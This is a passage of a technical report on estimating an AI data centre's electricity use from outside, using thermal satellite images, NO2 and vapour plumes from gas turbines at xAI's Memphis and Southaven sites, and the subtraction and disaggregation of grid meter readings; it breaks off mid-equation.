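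The main weakness is heavy reliance on one building. HeadTopics' *New Study Debunks Data Center Heat Island Theory Amid AI Expansion Debate*, an openly partisan account, reports that Jing's strongest analysis covers a single facility with clearly separate construction and operating periods. The daytime cooling figure comes from this facility. The article also reports that the cluster warmed by about 0.20°C at night, mostly early in the night. Jing attributed this warming mainly to heat stored during the day.

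Jing's design is much better at identifying the cause of a temperature change, and the evidence favours Jing's findings over the claim that waste heat causes 2°C of warming. This makes it harder to tell from surface temperature whether a data centre is running. At Jing's main site, an observer who expected a working data centre to warm its surroundings would have seen the land cool by about 2°C and might have concluded that the building was idle. The night images would not have corrected the mistake, because they showed no clear warming over the building either.

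Neither study was designed to measure activity, and both concern the ground more than individual cooling equipment. Harper reports that concentrated vents can warm the air by up to 1°C within a few hundred metres in dry climates. A fan deck can therefore be warm even if the neighbourhood is not, but an image will show this only if its pixels are small enough.

### Masking hot neighbours

Very hot neighbours need separate treatment because they affect a pixel's measured temperature far more than their area would suggest. At the wavelengths a thermal sensor uses, steel at 1,000°C radiates roughly 40 times as much as the same area of ground at ordinary temperatures. Ten square metres of such steel exposed at mill C would raise a Landsat pixel's measured temperature by about 3 K, six times the effect of the 500 square metre fan deck.

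The usual remedy is to mask nearby heat sources, which means leaving their pixels out of the analysis. VIIRS Nightfire, a satellite data product that HAQAST describes, can help find them. It uses infrared images taken at night to estimate a source's temperature, area and heat output, and its operators monitor more than 20,000 sites every night. The records also show how sources vary over time, so an observer could compare the facility on nights when a neighbouring gas flare was burning with nights when the flare was out.

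A mask works only if the observer knows about every important neighbour and none of them shares a pixel with the target. If part of mill C lies in the same pixel as site A's chillers, a mask removes both. Nightfire wouldn't help with data centre B either, because it is suited to flames and furnaces, and equipment only 10 K warmer than its surroundings doesn't stand out in the same way.

### What sharper images add

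Pixels 3.5 m across would largely avoid mixing the facility's heat with that of its surroundings. The 500 square metre fan deck would fill about 40 of these pixels and show its full 10 K of extra warmth. The observer could also tell which side of the fence between site A and data centre B the heat was on.

In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released a thermal image at this resolution of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The company says the heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards clearly shows which parts of the facility are active and which are dormant. SatVu didn't name the mine, but Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Riot Platforms has a 700 MW mine in Rockdale.

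The image is good evidence that a satellite can detect differences in heat within one large site, but weaker evidence for SatVu's broader claims. The company describes the activity as near-real-time, but according to Space.com the image probably dates from 2023, because the HotSat-1 satellite failed that December. SatVu's announcement gives no power estimate and doesn't compare the image with the mine's electricity records, which would show whether the apparently dormant parts were really off.

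SatVu has since launched a replacement, HotSat-2. *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure*, published by Developments Today, reports that the company released images from the satellite in May 2026 and said they showed a refinery in Cuba processing crude oil, reduced activity at India's Jamnagar refinery and continuous production at a gas plant in Australia. The Jamnagar claim is the most relevant to site A because it concerns a partial reduction, not just whether a plant is on or off. But refineries contain furnaces and hot pipes, so their thermal contrast is much greater than a data centre's.

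Neighbours can cause errors even in a sharp image. Warm exhaust from a neighbouring data centre can enter the facility's chillers and raise their temperature when the facility's load hasn't changed. Transformers lose a small fraction of the power passing through them as heat, so a warm transformer suggests that electricity is flowing but doesn't show which customer is using it.

### From degrees to megawatts

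To turn a corrected temperature into a power estimate, an observer needs images of other data centres whose power is known. The observer can measure how many degrees each one adds per megawatt and apply that ratio to site A. This assumes that site A has similar cooling equipment and runs its fans similarly.

The exhaust temperatures from Arizona show how large this error could be. Suppose site A's load is 300 MW, the calibration sites' exhaust is 10 K warmer than the surrounding air, and the observer assumes that site A moves as much air per megawatt as they do. If site A's exhaust were only 7.8 K warmer because its fans ran faster, the observer would estimate 234 MW. At 13.9 K, the upper end of the measured range, the estimate would be 417 MW. These estimates assume that the satellite measures the exhaust temperature without any error, including from neighbours.

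Heat from neighbours at the calibration sites also biases the estimates. If it adds 20% to the warming attributed to those data centres, the ratio of degrees to megawatts will be 20% too high. Every later power estimate for an isolated site will then be about a sixth too low, even if the image of that site is flawless.

Nuclear monitoring offers a precedent for the simpler question of whether a site is on. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes an experiment in which analysts and students combined HotSat-1's thermal images with ordinary photographs and other public information. They confirmed that a dormant North Korean reactor was "now likely operational". They gave no figure for its output, so there is no error estimate that an observer could apply to site A. Reactors can also be easier to observe than data centres,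 because some discharge warm water into a river or lake and heat a surface that a satellite can see, whereas an air-cooled data centre releases its heat into the nearly transparent air.

Comparing site A with its own earlier images avoids some of the calibration problem, because the equipment stays the same. If 40 pixels of fan deck were 10 K warmer than their surroundings on one calm night and no warmer than them on the next, the observer could reasonably infer that the load on those chillers had stopped or moved elsewhere. A fall from 300 to 200 MW would be much harder to see, because the fans might slow down by a third and leave the exhaust and the deck as warm as before.

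## Can exhaust and vapour reveal a site that generates its own power?

If site A ran on its own gas turbines, the substation meter would show only the neighbours' 600 MW, whether site A was busy or idle. But the turbines would release carbon dioxide (CO2) and nitrogen oxides (NOx, a mixture of nitric oxide and nitrogen dioxide), which some satellites can measure. Some power plants and data centres also release water vapour that appears as a white plume in ordinary satellite images.

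### From exhaust to megawatts

Two equations connect a turbine's exhaust with its electricity:

**emission rate = fuel energy × emission factor**

**electricity = fuel energy × efficiency**

The emission factor is the mass of gas released per unit of fuel energy. To generate 300 MW at 40% efficiency, site A's turbines would burn 750 MW of fuel, or 2,700 gigajoules an hour. Natural gas releases about 56 kg of CO2 per gigajoule:

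2,700 GJ/h × 56 kg/GJ ≈ 151,000 kg/h, or about 150 tonnes an hour

An observer would work backwards from emissions to power. The carbon content of natural gas varies little, so the main unknown is the turbines' efficiency. If they were only 30% efficient, the same 150 tonnes would correspond to 225 MW.

NOx is much less predictable. It forms in the flame from nitrogen in the air, and the amount emitted depends on the burner and on whether the turbine has selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which uses ammonia and a catalyst to remove most of the NOx. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, estimate that turbines at one AI site emit 0.46 kg of NOx per megawatt-hour without SCR and 0.04 kg with it. At those rates, site A would emit 138 kg an hour without SCR and 12 kg with it while drawing the same 300 MW.

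### What satellites can detect

A site's CO2 is hard to detect because the air already contains so much of it. The air above each square metre of ground holds about 6.6 kilograms. With a wind of 3 metres a second and a plume 2 km wide, site A would add about 7 grams, an increase of about 0.1%. Forests and soils can easily mask a change that small.

*Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* (2024) reviews published studies of CO2 plumes and concludes that their detection limits restrict them to the largest power plants. The studies have few measurements, and one obtained only 20 estimates from 14 plants between 2014 and 2018. Site A would emit about 1.3 million tonnes a year, while the largest emitter among power plants in the area of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity company, emitted 9.4 million tons of greenhouse gases in 2023,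 according to the Nashville radio station WPLN.

Nitrogen dioxide (NO2) stands out better because it breaks down within hours instead of building up in the air. NASA's TEMPO instrument measures it over the United States every daylight hour, with pixels of about 2 by 4.5 km. Using four months of TEMPO data, Qiang and colleagues estimated a detection limit of about 100 kg of NOx an hour at the site they studied. That corresponds to about 220 MW of generation without selective catalytic reduction (SCR), or 2,500 MW with it.

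Site A's plume would therefore be detectable without SCR but far too weak to detect with it. Even without SCR, a drop to half power would cut emissions to 69 kg an hour, which is below the detection limit, so an observer could mistake it for a shutdown.

### Separating one plume from another

A satellite measures how much NO2 is in the air, and the observer needs to know how fast the turbines release it. The usual method is to add up the gas in a slice across the plume and multiply by the wind speed:

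**NOx emission rate = wind speed × NO2 in the slice × ratio of NOx to NO2**

A 20% error in wind speed causes a 20% error in the result. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) uses a ratio of 1.38 and repeats the calculation at several distances downwind. It averages only the highest fifth of the results, because some NO2 has not formed yet near the turbines and some has already broken down farther away.

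The simplest background correction is to subtract the NO2 level measured upwind of the source. This works for an isolated power plant, but in a city other sources may also lie downwind. For a city site, Gauld and colleagues subtract a map of the same area from before the turbines arrived, scaled to match the current upwind level. This assumes that the geographical pattern of emissions from the other sources has not changed.

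To make a weak plume easier to detect, an analyst can rotate each image around the target so that the wind always blows the same way, then average the images. The target's plume becomes clearer because it falls in the same place each time, while a neighbour's emissions spread around the image. If the wind usually comes from one direction, the neighbour's emissions spread only partly.

An analyst who knows where the sources are can also estimate them jointly. A wind model predicts how much each source adds to each pixel per kilogram emitted, and the analyst looks for the emission rates that best fit all the pixels. Suppose site A's turbines and a neighbouring power plant lie side by side across the wind, and the model gives:

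pixel 1 = 1.0 × site A + 0.1 × power plant = 145

pixel 2 = 0.1 × site A + 1.0 × power plant = 64

The two readings are consistent only with emissions of 140 kg an hour from site A and 50 kg an hour from the power plant. If the wind blows along the line between them, the plumes overlap, and the reading in every pixel downwind of both sources is proportional to their combined emissions. The data then show a total of 190 kg an hour but not how much comes from each source. Images from a day with a crosswind can separate the two if they are far enough apart. If they are closer together than the width of a pixel, their plumes look nearly the same in any wind, and the observer needs separate information about one of them.

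### How accurate are the measurements?

Stack monitors continuously measure emissions at some American power plants, so researchers can check satellite estimates against those measurements. Gauld and colleagues did this for seven isolated plants, using two-week averages. The satellite estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, ranging from 1.44 to 1.89 across plants. Gauld and colleagues also cite one earlier study with TEMPO whose estimates were too low by a factor of four and another whose estimates were about 30% too low.

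The analyst can correct a consistent bias by multiplying the estimates by a factor, as Gauld and colleagues do, but this doesn't remove random error. In their calibration, that error is typically 213 kg an hour for a single two-week estimate, more than site A's emissions without SCR.

### The turbines at Southaven

The turbines for xAI's Colossus 2 are in Southaven, Mississippi, about 1.5 km from the data centre. The first arrived in August 2025, and a year later there were 69, with a total capacity of 1,771 MW. Only 14 had selective catalytic reduction (SCR), and xAI doesn't publish hourly emissions. Mississippi's environmental regulator treated the turbines as mobile equipment exempt from air permits, but in October 2026 a federal judge ruled that they were not mobile sources (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*). The regulator maintains that the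 turbines comply with state rules (Mississippi Today, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026).

TVA's Southaven gas plant is about 1.5 km from the turbines, too close for TEMPO to separate the two reliably, but stack monitors show that it emitted only about 21 kg of NOx an hour. TVA's Allen plant, 14 km to the north-west, also reports its emissions. Qiang and colleagues calculate that the two plants would have needed to emit about 75 times as much NOx as they did to cause the observed rise in NO2. Traffic and the turbines at Colossus 1 are other possible sources.

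Both research teams found strong evidence of a new source. Gauld and colleagues found that average NO2 within 10 km was 50% higher in April to July 2026 than in the same months of 2025, and that the highest levels had moved from over Memphis to just north of the turbines. Qiang and colleagues found that the rise was the most anomalous among 656 American urban locations in any year since 2020.

Qiang and colleagues also checked whether a change in the wind had simply moved the city's existing pollution. They rotated matching images from 2024, 2025 and 2026 using the winds of one year at a time. The extra NO2 formed a clear downwind plume with the 2026 winds but almost no plume with the earlier winds, as expected if the source was new. Construction machinery was another possible cause, but they found no significant rise while builders were preparing the site, or at a large data centre under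 construction in Louisiana.

The teams' figures for the amount of NOx are very different:

| Basis of the estimate | Period | NOx, kg an hour |
|---|---|---|
| TEMPO, before calibration (Gauld and colleagues) | March to mid-August 2026 | 489 |
| TEMPO, after calibration (Gauld and colleagues) | March to mid-August 2026 | 870 ± 165 |
| Turbine records and emission factors (Qiang and colleagues) | April to July 2026 | 216 |
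| Pipeline gas deliveries and stack tests (Qiang and colleagues) | Mid-July to September 2026 | 181–309 |
| Permit limits for 41 permanent turbines, all with SCR | Under construction | 47 |

The gap greatly affects any power estimate. With Qiang and colleagues' emission factors, the whole fleet would average about 0.37 kg of NOx per megawatt-hour. At that average, emissions of 216 kg an hour would correspond to roughly 590 MW, and 870 kg an hour to about 2,350 MW. The higher figure exceeds the fleet's total capacity, so either the satellite estimate is too high or the turbines emit far more than 0.37 kg per megawatt-hour.

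Either is possible. Gauld and colleagues calibrated their method on isolated plants, using a different background correction from the one at Southaven. Qiang and colleagues applied June running hours to the whole period, and some of their supporting stack tests come from similar turbines elsewhere. The gas deliveries support their estimate of fuel use but don't show how much NOx each unit of fuel produces. The deliveries are better evidence of power than the plume, because an observer can estimate electricity output from fuel energy without knowing the NOx emissions.

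Gauld and colleagues also derive an emission factor of 0.93 kg per megawatt-hour for the turbines without SCR, but they divide by installed capacity, so the factor is correct only if those turbines ran at full power all the time. An observer who used it to calculate power would get the installed capacity back.

The timing of the plume is also hard to interpret. Gauld and colleagues first detected it in December 2025, four months after the first turbines arrived, and took the delay as a sign that only part of the fleet was running. But seven of the first eight turbines had selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which cuts nitrogen oxide emissions, according to Qiang and colleagues, so they could have run at full power without producing a detectable plume.

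A better test may come in 2027, when the authorisations for most turbines without SCR expire. NO2 should fall clearly once those turbines are removed. A fall would strengthen the evidence linking the plume to the turbines, but it wouldn't determine the emission factor.

### The earlier dispute in Memphis

Colossus 1 is harder to isolate because it stands in an industrial area with a power plant, a steelworks and a refinery. According to Oil & Gas Watch, its turbines emit more NOx than the refinery, a chemical plant, a gas power plant and Memphis airport combined. TIME's *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* reports that the 35 turbines once on the site could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons a year, or about 120 to 210 kg an hour. If the detection limit was similar to Southaven's, emissions from part-time running could easily have fallen below it.

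At TIME's request, researchers at the University of Tennessee compared satellite data from before and after June 2024. Average NO2 in the area rose by 3%, while peak levels next to the data centre rose by 79%. The researchers named the Allen power plant and traffic as possible contributors. The peak figure is weak evidence of steady operation because it compares the highest hourly readings, and one hour of still air can produce an extreme value.

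*Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, in The Conversation, describes work by University of Memphis researchers who concluded that air quality had barely changed. They used emission figures supplied by the company to model how pollution spread, compared satellite measurements of fine particles, and cited a two-day ground survey in June 2025 that agreed with the model.

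This doesn't rule out heavy use of the turbines. The model uses the company's figures as given, and it predicted a rise in fine particles of only about 1%, which a satellite would probably miss. Two days of ground readings are also weak evidence about the rest of the year. The two universities were mainly studying air quality, and their results are compatible because a modest source can raise NO2 nearby without changing the area's average much.

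Thermal images showed more clearly which turbines were on. In April 2025 the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 were in use, but TIME reports that environmentalists' images showed heat from 33 of the 35. A hot turbine may be running at low power, so the images don't show how much electricity the turbines generated.

### Vapour as a sign of operation

Climate TRACE, a coalition that estimates emissions worldwide, uses vapour to judge how hard some power plants are running. *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* describes how two of its members, WattTime and TransitionZero, trained models on satellite images paired with reported electricity output. The plants in the training data had capacities of at least 500 MW and burned mainly coal. They had either large cooling towers or wet scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the exhaust and leave it full of moisture.

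For plants with cooling towers, the models' typical error from a single image was 20 to 22% of the plant's capacity with the two better satellite systems. Always guessing the average would give an error of 34%. In most tests, combining images over 30 days reduced the error to between 15 and 20%, or 75 to 100 MW at a 500 MW plant.

*Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions* (2024) compared Climate Trace's figures with an independent estimate for 65 American plants where Climate Trace had used AI methods. The average difference was −1.1%, but the standard deviation was 46.4%. Errors at individual plants nearly cancelled across the group, so the small average difference doesn't show that the figure for any one plant is reliable.

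Vapour is easier than NO2 to trace to one site when neighbours are close, because the images have pixels of 3 to 30 metres and an observer can often see which tower a plume comes from. But warm, dry air makes the plume shrink or disappear, and the developers excluded scrubber images taken at 32°C or above. The satellites also pass in mid-morning, so they miss changes at night.

The method could in principle show that a data centre's own cooling towers are working, but the tests covered only power plants. It wouldn't suit the trailer-mounted turbines at Southaven, which have neither large cooling towers nor wet scrubbers. For plants without a usable satellite signal, Climate TRACE multiplies capacity by an average for the country and fuel, as *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (2025) explains. An observer could mistake the result for a measurement of the plant.

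### Whose electricity is it?

Exhaust shows how much electricity a plant generates, which may differ from how much the data centre uses. If site A generated 300 MW and sold 100 MW to the grid, its plume would look the same as if it used all 300 MW. With a battery, the site can also use electricity several hours after generating it.

The turbines at Southaven are fairly clearly linked to Colossus 2, because Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* describes them as its off-grid power supply. Colossus 1 also uses grid power, and TIME reports that TVA allocated it 150 MW in 2024, about 13% of the Allen plant's capacity. If Allen burned more gas to meet that demand, an observer who subtracted all of the plant's emissions as background would also remove some of the evidence of xAI's electricity use.

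## How is one facility's electricity use separated from its neighbours' on the grid?

An electricity meter measures power directly, so an observer with its readings doesn't need to estimate power from temperature or the amount of exhaust. The difficulty is working out which facility used the power. Readings averaged over minutes or hours can show how much power a site draws, but the repeated rises and falls in power during a training run are too fast to appear in them.

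### From the site's own meter to the balancing area

The farther a meter is from site A's point of interconnection, the more loads it covers:

| Level | Who holds the readings | Usual interval | What else the reading includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point of interconnection | The site and its utility | 15 minutes to an hour for billing, seconds for operations | Nothing, if the site has only one connection |
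| Feeder, a line from a substation to local customers | The utility | Seconds to minutes | Often thousands of homes and businesses |
| Substation | The utility or transmission company | Seconds to minutes | A few large loads or many thousands of small ones |
| Utility zone | The utility and the regional grid operator | Usually an hour in public data | Whole cities and industrial districts |
| Balancing area | The organisation that balances supply and demand there | An hour in US public data | Anything from one utility's customers to several states |

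The readings taken every few seconds come from SCADA, the grid operator's routine telemetry. Utilities and operators seldom publish them, so an outsider would need their cooperation or, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, espionage.

A feeder usually carries only a few megawatts, far too little for site A. A site that size normally connects to the high-voltage network, often through its own substation. In the running example the observer has readings only from a larger substation upstream, which supplies all four loads.

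A meter closer to the target helps only if it excludes the load that is being confused with the target. *A comparison of non-intrusive load monitoring methods for commercial and residential buildings* (2014) describes an attempt to pick out individual machines from a campus's electricity readings. Moving from a building's meter to a floor's meter made the results for an air-handling unit nearly perfect, but the results for a chiller were no better at the transformer than for the whole campus. Likewise, a meter that covered only site A and data centre B would exclude the mill and the town, but the observer would still have to separate two flat loads.

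### What the public grid data contain

The most detailed nationwide data in the United States come from Form EIA-930. EIA, the federal energy statistics agency, uses it to collect hourly demand from 65 balancing authorities, the organisations that match supply to demand in the 48 contiguous states. EIA requires most of them to report each hour's average demand within 60 minutes, rounded to the nearest megawatt. They also report a day-ahead demand forecast, generation by energy source and flows to neighbouring areas.

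Knowing a balancing area's total demand to the nearest megawatt is not enough to pick out a 300 MW site. If total demand is 50,000 MW, site A is only 0.6% of it. An observer who could predict everyone else's demand to within 2% could still be off by about 1,000 MW, more than three times site A's power.

Some balancing authorities also report demand by subregion, though these figures may take up to a month to appear. According to Catalyst Cooperative's *core_eia930__hourly_subregion_demand*, a cleaned version of the data, these subregions include load zones, weather zones and the areas of individual utilities. Regional grid operators publish similar figures. ERCOT, the operator for most of Texas, divides its territory into eight weather zones. PJM, which covers much of the eastern United States, has a zone for the utility Dominion that covers northern Virginia's data centres but also Richmond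 and Norfolk. In a zone with 20,000 MW of demand, a 2% error is 400 MW, still more than site A draws.

Another public source is Form 714, an annual filing to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). PNNL's *EIA Form 714 Annual Electric Balancing Authority Area and Planning Area Report* describes using it to work out how demand varies by the hour in planning areas, each of which is the responsibility of a particular utility. A planning area can be smaller than a balancing area, but it still contains far more than one site.

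*The Cheap Hours Don't Stay Cheap* (2026), a study of data centres that move their computing to hours with low electricity prices, uses both forms to describe regional demand. It takes the size of individual data centres from public facility information, including Epoch AI's map, and notes that these capacities are not verified operating demand. The study didn't try to extract single sites from the regional figures, but its choice of sources suggests that public grid data are of little use below the regional level.

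### Subtracting the neighbours

With a substation reading, the observer can estimate each neighbour and subtract it:

**site A = substation reading − data centre B − mill C − town D**

This assumes the list of neighbours is complete. Any load missing from it, including power lost in the wires, is counted in the figure for site A.

Suppose the substation meter reads 900 MW and is accurate to 1%, or 9 MW. The observer estimates B at 250 MW with an error of 40, C at 150 MW with an error of 30, and D at 200 MW with an error of 20. Subtraction gives 300 MW for site A. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel:

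√(9² + 40² + 30² + 20²) ≈ 55 MW

If they all push the result the same way, they add up:

9 + 40 + 30 + 20 = 99 MW

The estimate is therefore 300 ± 55 MW in the first case and about 300 ± 99 MW in the second. If each error is a standard deviation and the errors follow a bell curve, the true figure in the first case has roughly a two-thirds chance of being between 245 and 355 MW, and a 95% chance of being between about 190 and 410 MW. The observer could be confident that site A was on, but couldn't distinguish 300 MW from 250 MW.

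The errors in the neighbours' estimates are likely to be correlated if the estimates come from the same model. Suppose the observer uses one weather model for both data centre B's cooling and the town's air conditioners, and it predicts too little demand on very hot days. Both estimates will then be too low, and site A will seem to be computing more in every heatwave. The meter's error should not depend on the weather. If it is independent and the three neighbours' errors are perfectly correlated, the combined error is about 90 MW. If the correlation between each pair of neighbours is 0.5, the combined error is about 75 MW.

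By this calculation, data centre B would be the neighbour most worth measuring. An exact reading for it would reduce the independent error from 55 to 37 MW, more than one for the mill or the town would.

Some of the 55 MW error may matter less if the observer wants to measure a change. If the estimate for B is too high by the same 40 MW every day, subtracting Monday's result from Tuesday's removes that error. But if all the errors are independent from one day to the next, the difference between two days has an error of about 77 MW, which is larger than the error for either day.

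Without readings for the neighbours, the observer has to model their electricity use. *Grid Capacity Expansion under Data Centers and Electrified Manufacturing Large Loads* (2026), a planning study, assumes that data centres draw a constant 90% of their annual peak. An observer who put B's capacity at 278 MW and treated that as its peak would estimate its draw at 250 MW. But Epoch AI estimates that sites use 60–80% of their capacity on average, which would put B's draw between 167 and 222 MW. The observer would then have underestimated site A by 28 to 83 MW. Training can also make a data centre's power vary greatly within a short time, according to the same study. Assuming a constant load is therefore reasonable when planning a region's power lines ten years ahead, but not when estimating a neighbour's draw at a particular time.

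### Regression on weather, hour and calendar

Town D follows a routine, so the observer can predict much of its load without a separate meter. Regression finds how a reading usually varies with known conditions:

**load = base level + effect of hour and day + effect of temperature + remainder**

In *Real-Time Energy Disaggregation of a Distribution Feeder's Demand Using Online Learning*, Ledva, Balzano and Mathieu (2017) built two kinds of model to predict a feeder's load from everything except home air conditioners. One used a smoothed version of a previous day's load as the expected load at each minute. The other was a regression on variables such as the day of the week and the outdoor temperature, and was more accurate.

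Regression is good at removing loads that vary with these conditions, but much less useful for measuring a load that doesn't, because a constant 300 MW becomes part of the base level. Suppose the mill closes for a public holiday and the town draws 120 MW at four in the morning. The substation reading is then 670 MW. Subtracting the town leaves 550 MW for the two data centres, and weather data can't show how much of that each one uses.

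If the observer has readings from before site A opened, they can fit the model to the neighbours alone and subtract its prediction from today's reading. The remainder is the estimate of site A's use. This method assumes that the neighbours' use still varies with the weather and the calendar as it did then, so electricity used by any servers that data centre B has added since would be counted as site A's.

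A model fitted after site A opened has another weakness, because site A's demand also depends on the weather. In the earlier example, a heatwave raised site A's cooling and other overhead by 24 MW with no change in computing. Because demand at the substation rises with temperature, a regression could easily attribute those 24 MW to the town's air conditioners.

### Matching load steps to dated events

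If site A's operator announces a shutdown from 6 to 10 a.m., and the substation reading falls by 300 MW at 6 and rises by 300 MW at 10, the shutdown is the obvious explanation. If the neighbours' use didn't change at the same times, site A's shutdown cut 300 MW, and there is no need to estimate the neighbours' total. That figure is the site's whole load if the whole site shut down, but only part of it if a single building did.

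Averaging the drop in load over several shutdowns gives a better estimate than measuring one. Suppose ordinary changes at the mill and in the town cause an error of 60 MW in the drop measured at a single shutdown. The average over nine shutdowns would have an error of about 20 MW, since random errors in an average shrink with the square root of the number of events. The observer must get the shutdown dates from a source other than the meter data, such as maintenance notices, planning documents or images. Someone who first looks for large drops in the meter data and then searches for news to explain them will nearly always find a possible explanation, even when it is wrong.

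This method fails if one cause affects several loads. A very high electricity price might make both site A and the mill cut back in the same hour. A grid fault can reduce many loads at once, on a much larger scale. *Data Center Load Reductions* (Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026) describes a transmission fault in the eastern United States in July 2024, after which about 1,500 MW of data centre load dropped within seconds. An observer with a regional reading would have known the exact time and the probable cause of the drop, but not how much each facility contributed to it.

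A site's opening is often a poor event to use, because a gradual rise of 300 MW is much harder to distinguish from growth in the surrounding town than a sudden one.

### Comparison with similar areas

As with thermal images, the observer can use comparison sites where no data centre opened. *Neighbourhood NILM* (2015) describes a household version of this idea. It estimates how much electricity each appliance in a home uses by averaging appliance readings from the homes most similar in monthly consumption, floor area and number of occupants. This assumes that homes alike in these respects use similar amounts of electricity for each appliance.

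An analyst could estimate site A's electricity use by comparing its substation with similar ones elsewhere. If the substation supplied 580 MW before site A opened, and load at similar substations has since grown by 5%, the neighbours would now be expected to draw 609 MW. Subtracting that from the substation's current 900 MW leaves 291 MW for site A. Each percentage point of error in the growth rate changes this estimate by about 6 MW.

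Comparing the substation with similar ones gives quite a good result if the comparison is fair, but close matches may be hard to find. Few substations supply a data centre, a steel mill and a town, and each mill's output depends on its own orders. Areas that attract one large data centre also tend to attract others, so growth at ordinary substations may understate the growth in other loads near the facility.

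Wasil and colleagues cite economic research that compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suggested that the growth figures were exaggerated. They propose using the same kind of comparison to look for unauthorised data centres. Unexplained excess electricity use would justify a closer look at a region, but a new aluminium smelter would produce the same excess.

### Disaggregation, from households to substations

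Disaggregation tries to split a combined reading into its parts by recognising each load's pattern. The engineer George Hart developed the idea for homes in the 1980s. *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Monitoring* gives the example of a refrigerator that draws 250 watts and 200 units of reactive power. Reactive power flows back and forth between the grid and a device without doing any work. When both readings for the home rise by these amounts at the same moment, the refrigerator has probably switched on. The method collects all such rises and falls, groups those of similar size and matches each rise with a later fall.

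*Residential Energy Monitoring and Computerized Surveillance via Utility Power Flows* (Hart, 1989) reports a test in three homes, where a prototype monitor detected 75 to 90% of the times that the identified appliances switched on or off. The monitor could hang on a utility pole, out of the residents' sight, and Hart devotes most of the article to concerns about its use for surveillance.

Hart also lists loads that the method can't follow, including those that vary continuously and those that never switch on or off, and a large data centre can be both. *Nonintrusive Load Monitoring for Machines used in Manufacturing* (2019) found that 26% of 151 electrical loads in factories were motors with variable-speed drives. Nearly all of these had continuously varying demand, so a method based on switching was unsuitable for them. In the running example, Hart's method would probably be more useful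 for finding the mill's furnaces, which start and stop in large steps, and subtracting their demand from the reading. The remainder would include Site A's demand.

Researchers have since tried other methods on larger parts of the grid. Ledva and colleagues separated the electricity use of home air conditioners from the rest of the load on a feeder averaging 7.9 MW. Their method runs several models at once, checks each model's predictions against new readings and gives more weight to the most accurate ones. On one test day, the typical error in the air-conditioning estimate was 151 kW, or about 2% of the feeder's average load.

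There's little reason to expect an error as low as 2%, or 18 MW, at the 900 MW substation. Ledva and colleagues assembled their feeder from records of Texan houses and two Californian buildings, and trained the models on earlier readings from the same air conditioners. An outside observer has no such history for site A. Most of the accuracy came from knowing the loads beforehand. Across all the test days, using the live feeder reading reduced the average error only from 254 kilowatts to 211, even at the best setting tried.

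Yi and Wang (2022) come closer to the problem of site A in *Recent Results of Energy Disaggregation with Behind-the-Meter Solar Generation*, because they separate two industrial loads and a solar plant behind one substation. They designed two methods for training data in which the operator knows only some of the loads present. On 300 test samples, the total errors of these methods were 9% and 10%, compared with 21% and 37% for two older methods designed for fully labelled data.

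Site A's error depends on how the total error is divided among the four estimates. If the estimates add up to the reading, an overestimate for site A must be balanced by underestimates elsewhere, so site A's error can be at most half the total. That limit is about 40 MW if the total error is 9% of 900 MW, and about 167 MW if it is 37%. These limits are approximate, partly because Yi and Wang's measure doesn't count error beyond 100% of a load's size and so understates the worst failures.

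The results became worse when a load behaved in a new way. In one test case, Yi and Wang's better method had an error of 5%. When they replaced the solar output with a pattern absent from the training data, the error rose to 13%. The method reported greater uncertainty, which is useful, but some of the true values still fell outside its 99.7% confidence interval. This is a serious weakness for monitoring an AI site, where new chips or a different kind of work could change the pattern at any time.

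At the scale of a country, Koechlin, Bovera and colleagues (2025), in *A Blind Source Separation Framework to Monitor Sectoral Power Demand*, split Italy's hourly electricity demand into households, services and industry. They treated each day's demand as a mixture of a few typical daily curves:

**daily demand ≈ amount of each curve × shape of each curve**

Both the amounts and the shapes are unknown, and many combinations can fit the same data. To narrow them down, Koechlin and colleagues required the results to agree with each sector's annual consumption and with monthly indicators of its activity. They used data from 2021 and 2022 for this step and tested the method on data from 2023. The monthly estimates had correlations of 0.95 to 0.97 with the official indicators.

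These figures are less impressive than they look because a standard seasonal forecast that used no data from 2023 scored 0.96 to 0.97. A correlation also shows only that two series rise and fall together, so it wouldn't reveal an estimate that was consistently too high. Koechlin and colleagues couldn't check the rest because they had no hourly readings by sector.

In the study, industry was easier to separate than households or services because its daily curve was distinctive and hardly changed. Households and services were harder to tell apart because their curves were more similar. Two data centres with flat loads would be harder still, since each curve is a horizontal line. The method could not distinguish 300 MW for data centre A and 250 MW for data centre B from the reverse, unless the observer already knew something about one of them.

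Few studies have disaggregated electricity use above the level of a building, and none of them tested whether one data centre's use can be separated from another's.

### Estimating a load from line flows

A grid operator may be able to calculate how much power site A is using without a meter at the site, because the power entering any point on the network must equal the power leaving it. If lines bring 420 MW to the point where site A connects and other lines carry 120 MW away, site A is drawing 300 MW, apart from small losses.

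The accuracy of the estimate for site A depends on the size of the flows as well as the site's own load. Suppose 2,000 MW flows in and 1,700 MW flows out, each measured to 1%. The errors are 20 and 17 MW, which combine to about 26 MW if they are independent. That is about 9% of site A's 300 MW load, a rather rough result even with good meters, because the load is a small difference between two large flows.

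If some lines have no meter, the operator can use a model of the network. The model contains the lines' electrical properties and the positions of switches, and predicts how a change in load at one place affects the flow on every line. Suppose a rise of 1 MW at site A adds 0.6 MW to line 1 and 0.4 MW to line 2, while a rise of 1 MW at another data centre, at a different substation, adds 0.3 and 0.7 MW. If the flow falls by 90 MW on line 1 and by 60 MW on line 2, the changes satisfy:

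0.6 × site A + 0.3 × other data centre = −90

0.4 × site A + 0.7 × other data centre = −60

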